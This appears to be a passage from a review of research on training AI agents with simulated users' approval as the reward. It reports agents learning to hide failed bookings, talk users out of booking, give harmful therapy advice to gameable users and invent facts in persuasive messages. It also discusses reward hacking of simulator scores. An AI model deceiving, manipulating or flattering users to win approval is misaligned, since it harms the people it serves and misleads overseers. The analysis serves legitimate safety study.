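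The second repair used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale for harm. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch. This happened even though the veto model had access to the tool's error and its prompt listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

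Having the agent reason privately before replying didn't solve the problem either. The therapy agent usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the agent had notes that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but only one of its 20 answers advised him not to take it.

### Were these users built to be exploited?

A sceptic could say that Williams and colleagues' results follow from how they set up the simulations. In the rating prompt for a gameable user with a spending problem, they wrote that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the booking setting, the prompt included the line "The user doesn't like errors", and they told the agent that the user wouldn't learn of an error unless the agent mentioned it. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing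 had a good experience and then rated the agent more highly, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. In their view, the results matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback that rewards harm. They give several reasons to expect this: some people like to hear that they're right, some rate a reply before its consequences appear, many can't see what the agent did, and a few may want to corrupt the training.

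This reply works best for the booking agent, because any customer who can't see the tool calls, gullible or not, could believe a false confirmation and rate it highly. It is less complete for the therapy agent, which also needs a reliable way to recognise the minority of users who can be gamed. Real users reveal a lot about themselves, especially to a chatbot with a memory, but how well an agent could pick out that minority is an open question.

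No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues say that deploying the agents repeatedly to collect people's ratings would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general idea that training on people's approval can teach a model to mislead them, but it didn't test whether an agent would single out vulnerable people.

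They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something extremely harmful occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback or engagement. This fits their account, but a few cases can't show that the training was responsible.

### Training on a simulated user's mood

Approval is easier to defend as a reward when the user wants comfort, because the goal is then close to making the user feel better. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to support simulated users dealing with problems such as academic stress or a quarrel. DeepSeek-V3 played the users, each with a persona, background, goal and hidden intention. After every reply, it reasoned about how the user would feel, updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 and wrote the user's next message. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

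The agent's average emotion score on a benchmark of such conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 after training with PPO and a requirement to reason before replying. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations ending at the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%, while the share ending below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The agent's score in everyday conversation also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, and it lost little of its mathematical ability.

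These gains are large, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied the emotion scores in both training and testing. The gains could therefore reflect better emotional support, skill at getting high scores from DeepSeek-V3, or both. Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the persona and the conversation. Developers can read that reasoning, but they can't use it to verify that a person would have felt better.

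The paper also cites evidence that the score correlates strongly with an established relationship questionnaire and with ratings of empathy, which is a good reason to use it as a measure. But the correlation may weaken once an agent is trained to raise the score, because the agent can learn replies that please the simulator more than they would please a person.

During training, the agent used much more praise and deep empathy, while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. The little advice it gave had a better effect on the simulated user's mood than before. Wang and colleagues interpret the change as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. That may be right for someone who mainly wants to be heard, but the same reward could also teach an agent to praise a bad plan. To rule out reward hacking, they checked whether the agent was just writing longer replies, and concluded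 that it wasn't. Testing the agent on simulated users with bad plans would be more direct.

Training with a harsher simulated user produced a worse agent. The harsher user was more reserved and accepted the agent's approach 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the original. An agent that reasoned before replying scored 66.4 after training with the harsher user, compared with 79.2 after training with the original. Without reasoning, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. The agents trained with the harsher user also did worse than those trained with the original when both were tested on the harsher user, so familiarity with the milder user doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak agent too little feedback to learn from. When the reward is the simulated user's mood, a user who is harder to please gives less reward even for a helpful reply.

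### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a different kind of approval, in which a simulated audience chooses between two competing versions of a message. Their agents wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 people. El and Zou took the personas from an existing dataset, so they didn't design the audience to prefer false claims. They also instructed the agents to stay truthful.

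They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The simpler method trained each model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience members' thoughts about both versions.

The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected the harm, before and after training. El and Zou had human evaluators check the accuracy of these detections.

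| Task and model | Gain | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |

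Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

Some of the errors were small inventions. One pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check them against the product description or the article. The booking assistant's users couldn't check what it told them either.

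The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it was, because some of the figures it pairs come from different training methods or models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. In the elections task, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and method, but the rise was from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts.

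It's also doubtful that lying sold the products. Llama's misleading pitches increased by only 0.32 percentage points, so even if each extra one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain at most 0.32 points of its 5.93-point gain. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, the misrepresentation looks more like a side effect of learning to write livelier pitches than the main reason for their success. It is still a serious problem, because a developer who looked only at sales would have no reason to notice it.

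El and Zou tested one result with people. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is very unlikely to be chance. This confirms that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for sales pitches and stated preferences. It doesn't show that false claims caused the preference, and El and Zou didn't repeat the comparison for elections or social media.

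### Simulators with more realistic ratings

If simulated ratings are too generous or reward the wrong things, an obvious remedy is to make them more like people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Before writing each message, the simulator privately produces a thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5 and shorter notes, such as whether the assistant followed the instruction. The rating can serve as a reward.

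The simulators learned from about 130,000 real conversations in WildChat. The users hadn't given ratings, so the ratings in the training data are Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of what the users thought, based on the conversations.

The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with people's ratings on 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on mathematics or documents and then rated it. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the conversations.

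| Simulator size | Prompted model | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Training helped the two smaller simulators most, and the improvement for the largest wasn't statistically significant. A correlation of about 0.4 is useful, but it is weak enough that an agent could raise the simulated rating without pleasing people.

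Naous and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, in conversation with the 4-billion-parameter simulator. They tested it on a set of realistic requests, each with a checklist of requirements. Its score rose from 28.8% to 41.4% when the simulator's rating was the reward, and to 41.1% when a separate judge provided the reward. The difference between the two results is well within the variation between test runs. The clearer benefit was that training without the judge used less than half the computation.

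This result shows that training on approval can improve an assistant at ordinary tasks, which is encouraging for developers who want an inexpensive reward. But the checklist measures whether a reply meets the user's requirements, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal flattery. People's ratings helped validate the simulator, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies, so the results don't show that the assistant became better for people.

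More realistic ratings also wouldn't remove the incentive that Williams and colleagues found. Naous and colleagues restrict their simulator's private thoughts to what a user could observe, such as formatting or an ignored instruction. That makes sense for predicting what people will think. But a traveller can't observe a failed booking that the agent hides from her, so a simulator that predicted her rating perfectly would still reward the agent for hiding it.
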